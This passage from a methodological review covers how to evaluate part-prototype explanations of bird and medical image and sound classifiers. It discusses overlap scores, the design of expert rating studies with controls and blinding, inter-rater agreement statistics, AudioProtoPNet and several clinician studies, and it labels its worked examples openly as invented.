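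Coarse or incorrect annotations also limit both scores, as Klotz and colleagues note. A feature that responds perfectly to "spotted breast" may still not help separate two species with spotted breasts.

### Whether agreement with experts is the right target

The main weakness of overlap scores is that they don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier. A program that ignored the classifier and copied the annotator's outlines would score a perfect 1 for any model, even an untrained one. A faithful explanation of a network that relied on branches would score close to zero. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a network uses the same concepts as people. High overlap is therefore evidence of plausibility, and low overlap could mean either a poor explanation or a model that uses unfamiliar cues.

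How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A learner needs marks that work in the field, so it is reasonable to require that the explanation agree with a guide, though it must also reflect the model. Someone looking for faults in the model needs to see the cues that disagree with the guide. The difference also affects research on other animals. Tech4Animals, a research group at the University of Haifa, describes a framework that measures how well attribution maps align with the eyes, ears and mouth in models of cat pain, horse pain and dog emotions. The framework is meant both to confirm known signs and to find new ones, but a new sign may lie outside the regions that researchers already consider important.

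Biologists looking for unknown traits have even less reason to favor models whose features match the marks experts already use. *What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) presents HComP-Net, a model designed to find features that related species share. The model follows an evolutionary tree of 190 bird species from CUB-200-2011. At each branching point, it learns prototypes that should appear in every species on one branch and in none of the species on the others.

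The program detects prototypes that fit only some species on a branch by taking a prototype's highest similarity score in each species and multiplying these scores. A single low score makes the product small. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65, while 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 give 0.04, so the second prototype does not represent a trait common to all three species. The finished model excluded 16.5 per cent of its prototypes as too specific.

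The remaining prototypes had an average purity of 0.77, compared with 0.14 for HPnet, an earlier model that also used a tree. This purity measure is stricter than the usual one because it takes each body part's lowest score among the species on a branch. HComP-Net's accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for PIP-Net, which does not have to follow a tree. Manogaran and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from the photographs so the model could not use perches or water.

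For the western grebe, the prototypes moved from the neck to the area around the eye and then to the bill as the tree narrowed the comparison from distant relatives to the horned grebe. Manogaran and colleagues suggest that these prototypes reflect neck length, colour patterns around the eye and differences between the bills. The model only highlights the regions, and people interpret them as traits. The researchers are right to present the traits as hypotheses, because a shared appearance could have evolved separately in two species. Biologists would have to examine the actual birds to find out whether it did.

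Model features also don't need to agree with a guide if a program can search for diagnostic ones by comparing related species. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) tried this with insects in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*. Their program keeps a sparse-autoencoder feature if it makes up a larger share of the active features in a species than in its genus. A language model then describes the highlighted body part. Three domain experts rated samples of these descriptions.

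This rule comes closer to the meaning of "diagnostic" than overlap with a body part does, but it is lenient. At the 1 per cent threshold Pahuja and colleagues used in one configuration, a feature with a share of 3.0 per cent in the species and 2.9 per cent in the genus would pass. An entomologist might be unable to identify anything from such a small difference.

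## How to design a study in which experts rate explanations

Only a study with experts can show whether a birder would believe a prototype or do better with it. The result depends on which experts the researcher asks, which patches the questions cover and how the questions are worded. Suh and colleagues found few human tests of explanations and criticised those they did find. In many of them, the researchers asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared the new method with an alternative that was obviously worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors.

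Suppose a researcher wants ornithologists to judge a model's prototypes for the marsh warbler, the reed warbler and their relatives.

### Choosing the use and fixing the plan

The researcher first has to choose which use of an explanation to test. Here, an expert uses it to check the name a model proposes for each photograph sent to a recording scheme. The expert accepts or rejects the name, either with or without seeing prototypes.

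*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends registering the plan online before the study starts. This stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. The survey also recommends a small pilot study and interviews with experts about the planned measures.

Researchers should run some tests on explanations before asking experts to rate them. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a US Food and Drug Administration framework for medical AI, sets a fixed order for these tests. The first checks whether an explanation stays stable under small changes to the image, the second whether it agrees with expert annotations, and the third whether it is faithful to the model. Only explanations that pass all three go to medical experts, which saves the experts' time.

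A study of fault-finding should skip the comparison with annotations, which would remove the background patches that reveal a fault.

### Verifying expertise

Asking people whether they are experts is quick but unreliable. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) counted participants as having high birding expertise if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Level 4 required only a course in birding or some experience of it, which many people could claim without being able to tell a marsh warbler from a reed warbler.

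*Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) grouped people by how well they recognised birds. The researchers drew 15 participants from the lowest-scoring bins, 20 from the middle and 15 from the highest. This measures skill, but the best scorers in a sample may still not be experts, so a study that claims to use experts needs a pass mark fixed in advance.

The test should cover the species in the study and those that people confuse with them. In one task from the 2021 study, people saw a photograph and chose which of five others showed the same species. The researchers made this harder by drawing the five from a single order or family. For the warblers, the photographs should all come from one genus. Naming is a better test than matching, because someone can match two photographs by eye without knowing either bird. The test photographs should show birds that ringers caught and measured,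 so that the answer key does not depend on another expert's opinion.

A short test passes too many people who should fail. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, someone who can name 65 per cent of such birds has about a 12 per cent chance of passing with 20 photographs, but only about a 1 per cent chance with 60.

Expertise is also regional. CUB-200-2011 covers mostly North American birds, and a Dutch ringer who has handled thousands of reed warblers may never have had to tell two American sparrow species apart. The researcher should record where and for how long each person has watched birds, and assign each prototype only to people who passed the test for its group of species.

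The raters should have no stake in the method. Suh and colleagues note that many papers do not disclose how participants were related to the researchers, and they cite evidence that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped create. Experts are still valuable in preparing the material, but those who help with it should not also supply the ratings. For *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), a study with ornithologists and birders, two members of a Bavarian conservation association and a biologist trained in bird identification helped develop the questions. All three had been active in birding or related work for over 20 years. The researchers interviewed them about sample explanations, ran pre-studies and translated the material into German.

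### Sampling the prototypes

If experts rate a random sample of prototypes, the researcher can estimate the share of useful prototypes in the whole model. If they approve 20 of 50, the estimate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers who present a new model tend to illustrate it with its most attractive prototypes, and ratings of those show only how good the best ones are.

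In a study of how users check a model's answers, it makes sense to draw photographs at random and then sample from the prototypes that contributed most to each answer, since these are the ones a user would see. Sampling from the list of all prototypes instead would give an equal chance to those that hardly ever affect an answer. The photographs should include some that the model got wrong.

Experts should see several of each prototype's best-matching patches next to the region it matched in the new photograph, because a single patch may not show that the prototype matches several different features.

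### Hiding the method

Experts should not know which method produced a patch or which one the researcher hopes will win. All patches need the same size, border and caption, and their order should differ between participants. Details such as ProtoPNet's rectangles beside another method's smooth outlines can reveal the method. The person running the session can also reveal it by tone of voice, so ideally that person doesn't know either.

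Participants who expect an AI system to help may rate it highly for that reason alone, even when nobody gives them any hints. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) compares user studies with drug trials, where a placebo group keeps patients from knowing whether they received the treatment. The paper recommends placebo controls but acknowledges that they fail when participants can recognise them. In that case, the researcher can ask participants beforehand what they expect and adjust for their answers in the analysis.

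### Adding controls

If ornithologists call 60 per cent of a model's prototypes useful, the figure means little unless the researcher knows how often they would say the same about patches the model did not choose.

| Control | What the expert sees | What a high rating would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | A patch cut at random from the same bird | Almost any part of the bird looks useful to an expert |
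| Wrong species | A reed warbler's leg, presented as a marsh warbler's | Experts are not checking the patch against the species |
| Explanation without content | "This bird's features match those of a marsh warbler" | Experts are rewarding the presence of an explanation |

The random patch is the most demanding comparison because an expert can find something to say about most parts of a warbler. If experts found 60 per cent of the model's patches useful, and 45 per cent of random ones, the model's choice of patch would account for only 15 of the 60 percentage points.

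The wrong species has to be similar to the correct one. A random choice, like the one Borycki and colleagues used for their comparison, could pair a gull with a warbler, which an ornithologist would reject at a glance. At the end, the researchers should tell participants which patches were false, so that nobody leaves believing in a wrong field mark.

Researchers disagree about which explanations to use as baselines. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists random explanations among the suitable ones, but the team that ran the experiment described next considers random or false explanations generally inappropriate and prefers empty ones. Comparison with a random patch tests whether the model selects its patches well, while comparison with an empty explanation tests whether people respond to the content at all.

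### The empty-explanation experiment

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people's ratings can distinguish an informative explanation from an empty one. They recruited 189 people in the United States through the website Prolific and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives.

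Everyone practised on ten scenarios and, after each answer, saw the best age to file for benefits. One group got no explanation. A second got empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The third got informative ones, such as that the person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then answered ten new scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

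| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The group given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the group given empty ones, and earned higher bonuses. It also earned higher bonuses than the group given no explanations, though the difference in error was not significant (p = 0.073). The group given empty explanations did no better than the group given none.

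Participants were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were informative or empty. Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the difference in satisfaction was smaller than a chosen margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

The finding is weaker for a measure closer to usefulness, on which participants rated whether the explanations helped them understand the scenarios and gave them insight for later ones. Informative explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the statistical tests established neither a difference nor equivalence. People who did better in the test also tended to give higher ratings on this measure (r = −0.32 with error), while satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to performance (r = −0.07). Asking people what an explanation helped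 them do may therefore be more informative than asking whether they liked it.

Other results are mixed. The team's earlier study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found that people solving chess puzzles did better in tests after informative explanations than after empty ones. Among the work that Shymanski and colleagues review, Eiband and colleagues found that real and empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation system equally. But Nourani and colleagues, who used heat maps to explain an image classifier, found that meaningful and meaningless explanations led to different levels of confidence. Of these studies, theirs used the task closest to judging prototypes.

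Almost none of the participants in the pension experiment described themselves as experts, and Shymanski and colleagues note evidence that ratings are more informative when the raters know the subject. An ornithologist would probably notice that "this bird's features match those of a marsh warbler" names no feature. The experiment is a good reason to include the control, but it does not show that such an explanation would mislead ornithologists.

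### Asking four questions in order

A single usefulness rating does not show why an expert approved of a patch. Asking the expert four questions, one at a time and with no return to earlier ones, separates the possible reasons. The answers below are invented and concern the pale-leg prototype of the marsh warbler.

| Question | First ornithologist | Second ornithologist |
|---|---|---|
| What feature does this show? | A pale leg | A pale leg |
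| Is it diagnostic for this species? | Yes | No |
| Against which similar species? | Reed warbler | None; leg colour varies too much in autumn |
| Would you rely on it? | Together with other marks | No |

The first question should ask experts what feature the prototype shows, before they see the species name, because someone who reads "marsh warbler" will expect pale legs and may find them in a blurred patch. Experts should answer in their own words and must be allowed to say "I can't tell." If they name different features for the same prototype, their later answers are about different features.

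The expert then sees the name and says whether the feature is diagnostic. The third question makes this answer precise, since a mark can separate a marsh warbler from a reed warbler but not from a Blyth's reed warbler. The researcher can also check the answer to the third question against a guide or measurements.

The question about reliance comes last, so that a general liking for the patch cannot shape the other answers. It needs more options than yes and no, such as "on its own", "together with other marks" and "not at all". Hardly any ornithologist would identify one of these warblers from a single mark, so a yes-or-no question would make even a good prototype look like a failure.

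In the invented example, the two ornithologists see the same feature but disagree about how much it varies. If they had only rated whether the explanation was useful, one would have said yes and the other no, and the researchers could not have told whether one of them had misread the patch.

### Following the ratings with a measured task

Lago and colleagues say that only studies with medical professionals can show that an explanation is useful in medicine. They suggest having people do the task with and without the explanation and checking whether they do it better or faster with it. The warbler study can make the same comparison.

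Showing an expert a photograph first without the prototypes and then with them would not be a fair comparison, because a second look may improve the answer by itself. It is better for each expert to see each photograph once. Suppose 12 ornithologists each judge 60 photographs with the model's label attached. In 20 cases they see only the label, in 20 an empty explanation as well, and in 20 the prototypes. The photographs rotate between conditions from one expert to the next, so a set of easy pictures cannot favour the prototypes. Half the labels are wrong. These are invented results:

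| | Label only | Empty explanation | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The prototypes have made these experts more willing to accept any label. Whether this is a benefit depends on how often the model errs. If 10 per cent of its labels were wrong in real use, and people behaved as they did in the study, correct decisions would rise from 88 per cent with the label alone to 91.5 per cent with prototypes. But the experts would also accept four in ten of the wrong records instead of three, which a scheme that tracks rare birds might find unacceptable. A study should therefore report results separately for correct and wrong labels, as well as the total.

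The photographs need to be hard enough for an explanation to make a difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* advises that participants should have some background knowledge, but not so much that it biases their performance. Since a study for experts can't recruit weaker birders, it can instead use difficult photographs, chosen in the pilot so that experts without help are right perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

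The time it takes to use an explanation also matters. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140 per cent longer on average with a detailed graph of the model's evidence than with ordinary heat maps. Someone with 300 records to check might reject such an explanation even if it slightly improved accuracy.

To measure learning, the task would follow the pension experiment, with the explanations removed before the test. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) instead had participants sort 20 birds into species from generated descriptions alone. The species had overlapping features, such as two yellow birds and three with black wings, so one colour was not always enough to identify a bird. This kind of task shows whether a description contains enough information to identify a bird, but not whether it helps someone who is looking at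 one.

The task should use different photographs from those used in the ratings. A few of the rating questions are also worth repeating after the task, because Chromik and colleagues (cited by Shymanski and colleagues) found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after a test had shown them how much they understood.

### Measuring agreement between two ornithologists

Suppose two ornithologists have rated 50 prototypes as useful or not.

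| | Second says useful | Second says not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says useful | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| First says not useful | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 27 | 23 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Some of this would happen even if they had ignored the pictures. The first says "useful" 56 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "useful" for 0.56 × 0.54 of the prototypes and both "not useful" for 0.44 × 0.46:

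chance agreement = 0.302 + 0.202 = 0.505

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two actually reached:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 50 prototypes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.65. The researcher can conclude that the two ornithologists are responding to something in common, but not that either one's rating is a dependable measurement of a prototype. The share of useful prototypes is 40 per cent if both must approve and 70 per cent if one is enough, so the plan has to specify how to combine the ratings.

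Agreement between experts would not prove them right, because two people who learned from the same outdated guide could agree perfectly about a field mark that does not reliably identify the species.

Kappa also depends on how often the experts say yes. Suppose the two experts had agreed on "useful" for 33 prototypes and on "not useful" for 2, with the same 15 disagreements. Observed agreement would still be 0.70, but chance agreement would be 0.69 and kappa only 0.03. When experts approve nearly every prototype, their ratings contain little evidence that they can tell good prototypes from bad ones. Random patches and wrong species also help with this problem, because they give experts something to reject. Studies should still report kappa for the real prototypes alone, since easy controls would inflate it.

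### How experts' ratings differ from beginners'

Several studies have found that experts rate explanations lower than less experienced users do, though none of the studies involved birds. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 ratings of a system that answers questions about the components of two neural networks. On a five-point scale, beginners gave average scores of 4.17 and 4.40 for the two networks, intermediates 4.11 and 4.00, and experts 3.76 and 3.75. For usefulness alone, beginners gave 3.89 and 4.31, and experts 3.50 and 3.57.

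*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) found a difference in the same direction in a user study of an explanation module, but it was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.082). The experts were more critical of missing detail. In *Show Me How* (2025), better-informed users scored the explanations about 11 per cent higher for understandability than novices did, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.064). The novices trusted the system slightly more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people by how familiar they were with the claims an AI system was judging. Those who knew nothing about a claim rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation. Familiarity otherwise made no difference to the ratings.

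"Expert" means something different in each case.

| Study | Who had the expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chouman and colleagues | People labelled "expert", with no criterion given alongside the ratings | Lower ratings than beginners |
| *Explaining AI Without Code* | People who wanted technical detail to diagnose errors in a model | Lower ratings, not significant |
| *Show Me How* | "Informed" users, some of whom knew the weaknesses of chatbots | Higher ratings for understandability, not significant |
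| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | People with any prior knowledge of a claim; full knowledge was rare, at 2.5 per cent | No benefit from explanations over none in usefulness ratings |

The first three concern knowledge of AI more than knowledge of a subject like ornithology. An ornithologist may know nothing about neural networks and so resemble the beginners in one respect and the experts in another. It is reasonable to expect that someone who knows warblers will be harder to please than someone who does not, but this evidence does not show how much harder.

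Experts also disagree with one another. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) asked seven people to rate explanations of automatic control systems for greenhouses, buildings and a chemical process. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and ordered scales, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. Four of the seven were control engineers, one was a mathematician and two were psychologists. Some of the disagreement probably reflects this mix. A psychologist's view of whether an explanation is clear may be valuable, but there is little reason to expect psychologists and engineers to agree about whether it is technically correct.

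Experts can prefer one method overall without agreeing much on individual cases. Naagarajan and colleagues argue that their experts agreed more about which method was better than about how good each explanation was. In direct comparisons, the experts preferred the new method to LIME, an older one, 62 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the question. But two people who each independently chose the new method 68 per cent of the time, without looking at the explanations, would make the same choice in only 56 per cent of cases.

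Agreement was even lower in the study by Chouman and colleagues, with an average alpha of 0.02 for one network and −0.01 for the other. They attribute this to experts applying stricter standards throughout, and emphasise that pairs of raters were within one point of each other 76 to 78 per cent of the time. But people answering at random, with a 3 for 25 per cent of answers, a 4 for 45 per cent and a 5 for 30 per cent, would be within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time, and their average rating would be 4.05, close to the real one. Strictness also doesn't fully explain the low agreement. Kendall's W compares how people rank things, so it ignores whether someone is strict or lenient overall, yet it was only 0.26 and 0.08, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

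### Analysing many ratings from few experts

Five ornithologists who each rate 50 prototypes produce 250 ratings, but not 250 independent opinions. A strict rater is strict 50 times. A common approximation shows how much this costs when the aim is to estimate an average rating:

effective number of ratings = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each expert gives m ratings, N ratings in total carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between experts. If ρ is 0.10, 250 ratings from five experts who each rate 50 prototypes are equivalent to about 250 / 5.9, or 42, independent ratings. Having each expert rate 200 prototypes would take four times as much work and raise the equivalent number only to 48. Ten experts rating 50 prototypes each would raise it to 85.

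Ratings of the same prototype are related too, since a clear picture of a leg will please most people. A mixed-effects model accounts for both. For a yes-or-no rating, it could be:

log-odds of "useful" = a + b × real + expert + prototype

Here "real" is 1 for one of the classifier's prototypes and 0 for a control patch. The expert term shifts all of one person's ratings up or down, and the prototype term does the same for all ratings of one patch. The statistical model assumes that these shifts vary around zero and estimates how much they vary. The researcher is mainly interested in b, which measures how much more often experts approve of real prototypes than of controls.

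Suppose a is −1 and b is 1.5. For patches of average appeal, a lenient expert with a shift of +0.8 would approve of 79 per cent of real prototypes and 45 per cent of controls. A strict expert with a shift of −0.8 would approve of 43 per cent of real prototypes and 14 per cent of controls. Comparing raw percentages across experts could be badly misleading, because the strict expert approves of real prototypes less often than the lenient expert approves of controls. Yet both prefer real prototypes to the same degree on the log-odds scale, and the model can estimate this shared preference because each expert rated both kinds of patch.

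Experts may also differ in how strongly they prefer real prototypes. The researcher can let b vary between people to avoid treating one enthusiast's preference as typical. This usually widens the uncertainty.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a model of this kind to compare real explanations with empty ones. Two language models, rather than people, made 600 judgments about 60 groups of items. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent without an explanation, 45.8 per cent with an empty one and 47.9 per cent with a real one, and the differences were not significant. Difficulty varied so much that an item one standard deviation easier than average had about 11 times the odds of a correct answer, so an analysis without the grouping would have given a wrong estimate of the uncertainty.

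The researchers had only two judges, so they estimated each one's effect separately and did not treat them as a sample from a larger population. A study with two ornithologists could likewise describe those two people, but two are too few to estimate how much ornithologists in general differ. Having them rate more prototypes would not fix this, so once each expert has rated a reasonable number, the remaining budget should be spent on recruiting more experts.

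## Studies in which experts judged prototypes directly

Conservation projects record far more sound in forests and on farms than ornithologists can listen to. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) presents a part-prototype model for these recordings and describes how it could help ornithologists, but reports no test in which an ornithologist judged the model.

### From a recording to a confidence score

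AudioProtoPNet turns five seconds of sound into a spectrogram. A ConvNeXt network converts the spectrogram into a grid of vectors, much as ProtoPNet does with a photograph, and the model compares each prototype with every location in the grid. It uses cosine similarity where ProtoPNet uses distance:

similarity = (p · z) / (length of p × length of z)

Here p is the prototype, z is the vector at one location, and p · z is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. Their squared distance is 25, which ProtoPNet's formula converts to a similarity of only 0.04.

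The model keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, so a call can count wherever it occurs in the five seconds. It then calculates a separate confidence for each species:

confidence = sigmoid(bias + Σ weight × similarity)

The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training starts with a bias of −2 and weights of 1. Suppose a species has five prototypes with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is 2.1, which gives a confidence of 0.52 at the starting values. With no similarity at all, the confidence would be 0.12. Softmax, which ProtoPNet uses, would make the confidences for all species add up to 1, but several birds may sing at once. Each prototype counts only towards its own species and, as in PIP-Net, its weight cannot be negative.

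Heinrich and colleagues first trained the network with an ordinary classifier. They then removed the classifier, froze the rest of the network and trained the prototypes on top, penalizing similarity between prototypes of the same species. The prototypes therefore also show the features the network had already learned to extract.

AudioProtoPNet displays a prototype by finding the training clips most similar to it, five in the published examples, and drawing a rectangle around the best-matching region of each. Unlike ProtoPNet, which replaces the prototype's vector with that of one real patch, it leaves the vector unchanged, so none of the five clips is exactly the prototype. Together, though, they show whether the prototype responds to one sound or several.

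An ornithologist who knows a call by ear may not recognise its spectrogram. Heinrich and colleagues suggest converting prototypes back into sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is at each moment but discards the phase, which is the position of each wave within its cycle. The algorithm estimates the missing phase and rebuilds an approximate sound. Heinrich and colleagues report no listening test. Such a test could borrow from the capuchin toolbox, which lets experts hear the sound inside and outside a marked region.

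### Accuracy on field recordings

The training set contained about 1.5 million clips of 9,734 species from Xeno-Canto, a public collection of bird recordings. Heinrich and colleagues tested the model on seven sets of field recordings from places including the Amazon, Hawaii and the Sierra Nevada. The table gives averages over the seven sets.

| Model | AUROC | cmAP | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
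| AudioProtoPNet, one prototype per species | 0.88 | 0.40 | 60% |
| AudioProtoPNet, five per species | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt with an ordinary classifier | 0.84 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Perch, a leading bird-sound model | 0.84 | 0.36 | 61% |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a clip containing a species a higher confidence for that species than a clip without it. cmAP measures how well the model ranks clips containing a species above the rest. Both are averages over species, so a rare bird counts as much as a common one. Ten or twenty prototypes per species gave the same averages as five.

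Perch named a correct species more often than AudioProtoPNet on two of the seven sets. The gap was widest on coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica, where Perch was right 66 per cent of the time and AudioProtoPNet 52 per cent. For each set, the models chose only among the species in that set, which is much easier than choosing among 9,734.

Both models use the same network, but the lead over ConvNeXt may have little to do with prototypes as explanations. The ordinary classifier averages the vectors over the whole grid, which can drown out a short call, while the prototype classifier uses the best-matching location. Heinrich and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the lead and say the question needs more research. Higher accuracy would not show that the prototypes mean anything to a birder, as the bird classifier with car prototypes demonstrated.

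Later work has studied the model as a classifier. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) examines the calibration of several models, including the version with 20 prototypes per species. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This matters to someone checking records, but it doesn't show whether the prototypes make sense.

### Claims about ornithologists and the evidence for them

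In an appendix, Heinrich and colleagues list five benefits of prototypes for bird-sound classification. The support for each varies.

| Claimed benefit | What Heinrich and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model and data | Their own inspection of prototypes from two species |
| Trust and acceptance among ornithologists | An argument that people trust what they can verify |
| Discovering unknown features of bird calls | An earlier result on blue whale calls, where a network outperformed a human observer |
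| Collaboration between engineers and ornithologists | Proposals; the model has no mechanism yet for a person to select or remove prototypes |
| Teaching volunteers to identify birds | An argument that prototypes show people what to listen for |

In the AudioProtoPNet study, researchers compared ten prototypes, five each for the mountain chickadee and the yellow-rumped warbler, with descriptions in a field guide to bird sounds. They chose species from the Sierra Nevada because the literature describes those birds' calls well enough to make the comparison without extensive ornithological expertise.

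Four of the chickadee's prototypes matched sounds in the guide: the whistled song, the first and second parts of the "chick-a-dee" call, and the gurgle song. The fifth responded to all of these sounds, so it didn't represent any particular one. For the warbler, one prototype represented its most common call and two represented its song, which made one of them redundant. Another showed mainly background noise.

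The model had learned no prototypes for the alarm calls of either species, the warbler's flight call or the chickadee's contact call. Heinrich and colleagues warn that it is unlikely to recognise these calls. They also conclude that five prototypes per species are enough, because adding more didn't raise the accuracy. Both can be true only if the missing calls are rare in the test recordings or if extra prototypes would not have captured them either. An ornithologist could say which of the missing calls matter for a survey.

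The inspection also shows that a field guide is not always enough. Among the five clips closest to the warbler's call prototype, one was labeled Wilson's warbler and another brown creeper. Wilson's warbler has a very similar call, so the model may be confusing the two species. The brown creeper's call is not similar, and Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the clip is mislabeled, but they say an ornithologist would have to check.

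### The missing study with ornithologists

A single query of the preprint server arXiv found no study in which ornithologists rated the prototypes of an image or sound classifier. It could have missed work in ornithology journals, theses or conference posters.

The nearest evidence from bird experts concerns another kind of explanation. Bird experts helped develop the questions for *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), also titled *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept*. The study's method, CoReX, finds the visual features a network relies on, then learns rules about how they are arranged. For example, one rule distinguishes a teapot from a vase by the spout to the right of its handle. Finzel and colleagues report that explanations combining pictures and rules were more useful for assessing a classifier than pictures or words alone.

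Rules of this kind could express marks such as primary projection, which a part-prototype model does not score separately. Experts' approval of CoReX therefore can't be counted as approval of prototypes, and may even point to something prototypes lack.

### Four medical studies

Doctors have judged prototypes more directly. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two physicians rate prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted PIP-Net to brain scans and asked radiologists about its evidence for and against Alzheimer's disease. Two other radiologists took part in *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024), which concerns spinal fractures. PIP-Net's designers had earlier applied the original model to X-rays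 and skin photographs in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023).

| Subject | Experts | What they judged | Form of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | A cardiologist and an internist | All prototypes in the final model | Two ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Brain scans | Two radiologists | 35 prototypes | Three ratings from 1 to 6, plus written comments |
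| Spine fractures | Two radiologists | The three closest prototypes for each test image | Two yes-or-no questions |
| Ankle and hip fractures | One trauma surgeon | Prototypes compared with medical standards | Advice to the researchers, without ratings |

### Heart traces

ProtoECGNet assigns up to 71 labels to a ten-second ECG. Some of its prototypes cover the whole recording, which suits rhythm disorders. Others cover a window of about 0.94 seconds, in which a single heartbeat may have an abnormal shape. The model has 1,037 prototypes in total, calculated from the numbers of prototypes and labels that Sethi and colleagues give.

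The two physicians saw each prototype as an ordinary ECG printout on a red grid, with only its diagnosis. They rated how typical it was of the diagnosis ("representativeness") and whether noise made the trace hard to read ("clarity").

| Reviewer | Representativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Internist | 3.59 | 4.73 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend at most 0.07 points either side, but they describe only these two people's ratings. The gap of 0.70 between the two in representativeness suggests that the choice of expert matters more than the intervals indicate. The specialist gave the higher ratings on this question, whereas several studies of other explanations found that experts tended to be harsher.

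Sethi and colleagues describe no control traces, and a control is especially important for their first question. Every prototype comes from the ECG of a patient with the diagnosis, so a trace picked at random from the same patients might look just as typical. A high score would then reflect the dataset and not the model's choice. The clarity score has a similar weakness, since it could largely measure how clean the original recordings were.

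Two other choices may have raised the scores. The researchers excluded traces that the physicians identified as mislabelled, although a mislabelled prototype stays in the model, where a user could see it. The reviewers may also have helped build the model. A cardiologist and an internist sorted the 71 labels into groups before training, and members of a cardiology division and a hospital-medicine section co-wrote the paper.

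The physicians saw no new patients and no predictions, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the prototypes resemble the traces they match. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect on diagnosis, and call for a blinded study. They also cite Barnett and colleagues' earlier prototype model for brain-wave recordings, which came with a structured clinician study. That paper's title refers to improving clinicians' performance, which is a more useful outcome than a rating.

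### Brain scans

De Santi and colleagues trained PIPNet3D on scans from 243 people with Alzheimer's disease and 307 without it. They trained five versions on different splits of the data, which produced 35 prototypes in total. Each prototype is a small block of the brain that counts as evidence for one of the two classes.

The radiologists rated their agreement with three statements about each block:

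- Location: it lies in a region that Alzheimer's typically affects.
- Pattern: it looks abnormal if it counts towards Alzheimer's, and free of disease if it counts towards a healthy brain.
- Classification: the model's prediction from this block is correct.

They also wrote down which clues in the block were evidence for or against each diagnosis. The researchers averaged the two ratings and called a prototype coherent if the average was at least 3.5 out of 6. These counts follow from the rates they give for each version of the model.

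| Statement | Healthy prototypes | Alzheimer's prototypes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10 of 18 | 15 of 17 | 25 of 35 |
| Pattern | 17 of 18 | 14 of 17 | 31 of 35 |
| Classification | 17 of 18 | 15 of 17 | 32 of 35 |

The cut-off is lenient, since a prototype passed even if one radiologist gave it a 2 and the other a 5. The median rating for location was exactly 3.5, so a slightly stricter rule could have reduced the 25 considerably.

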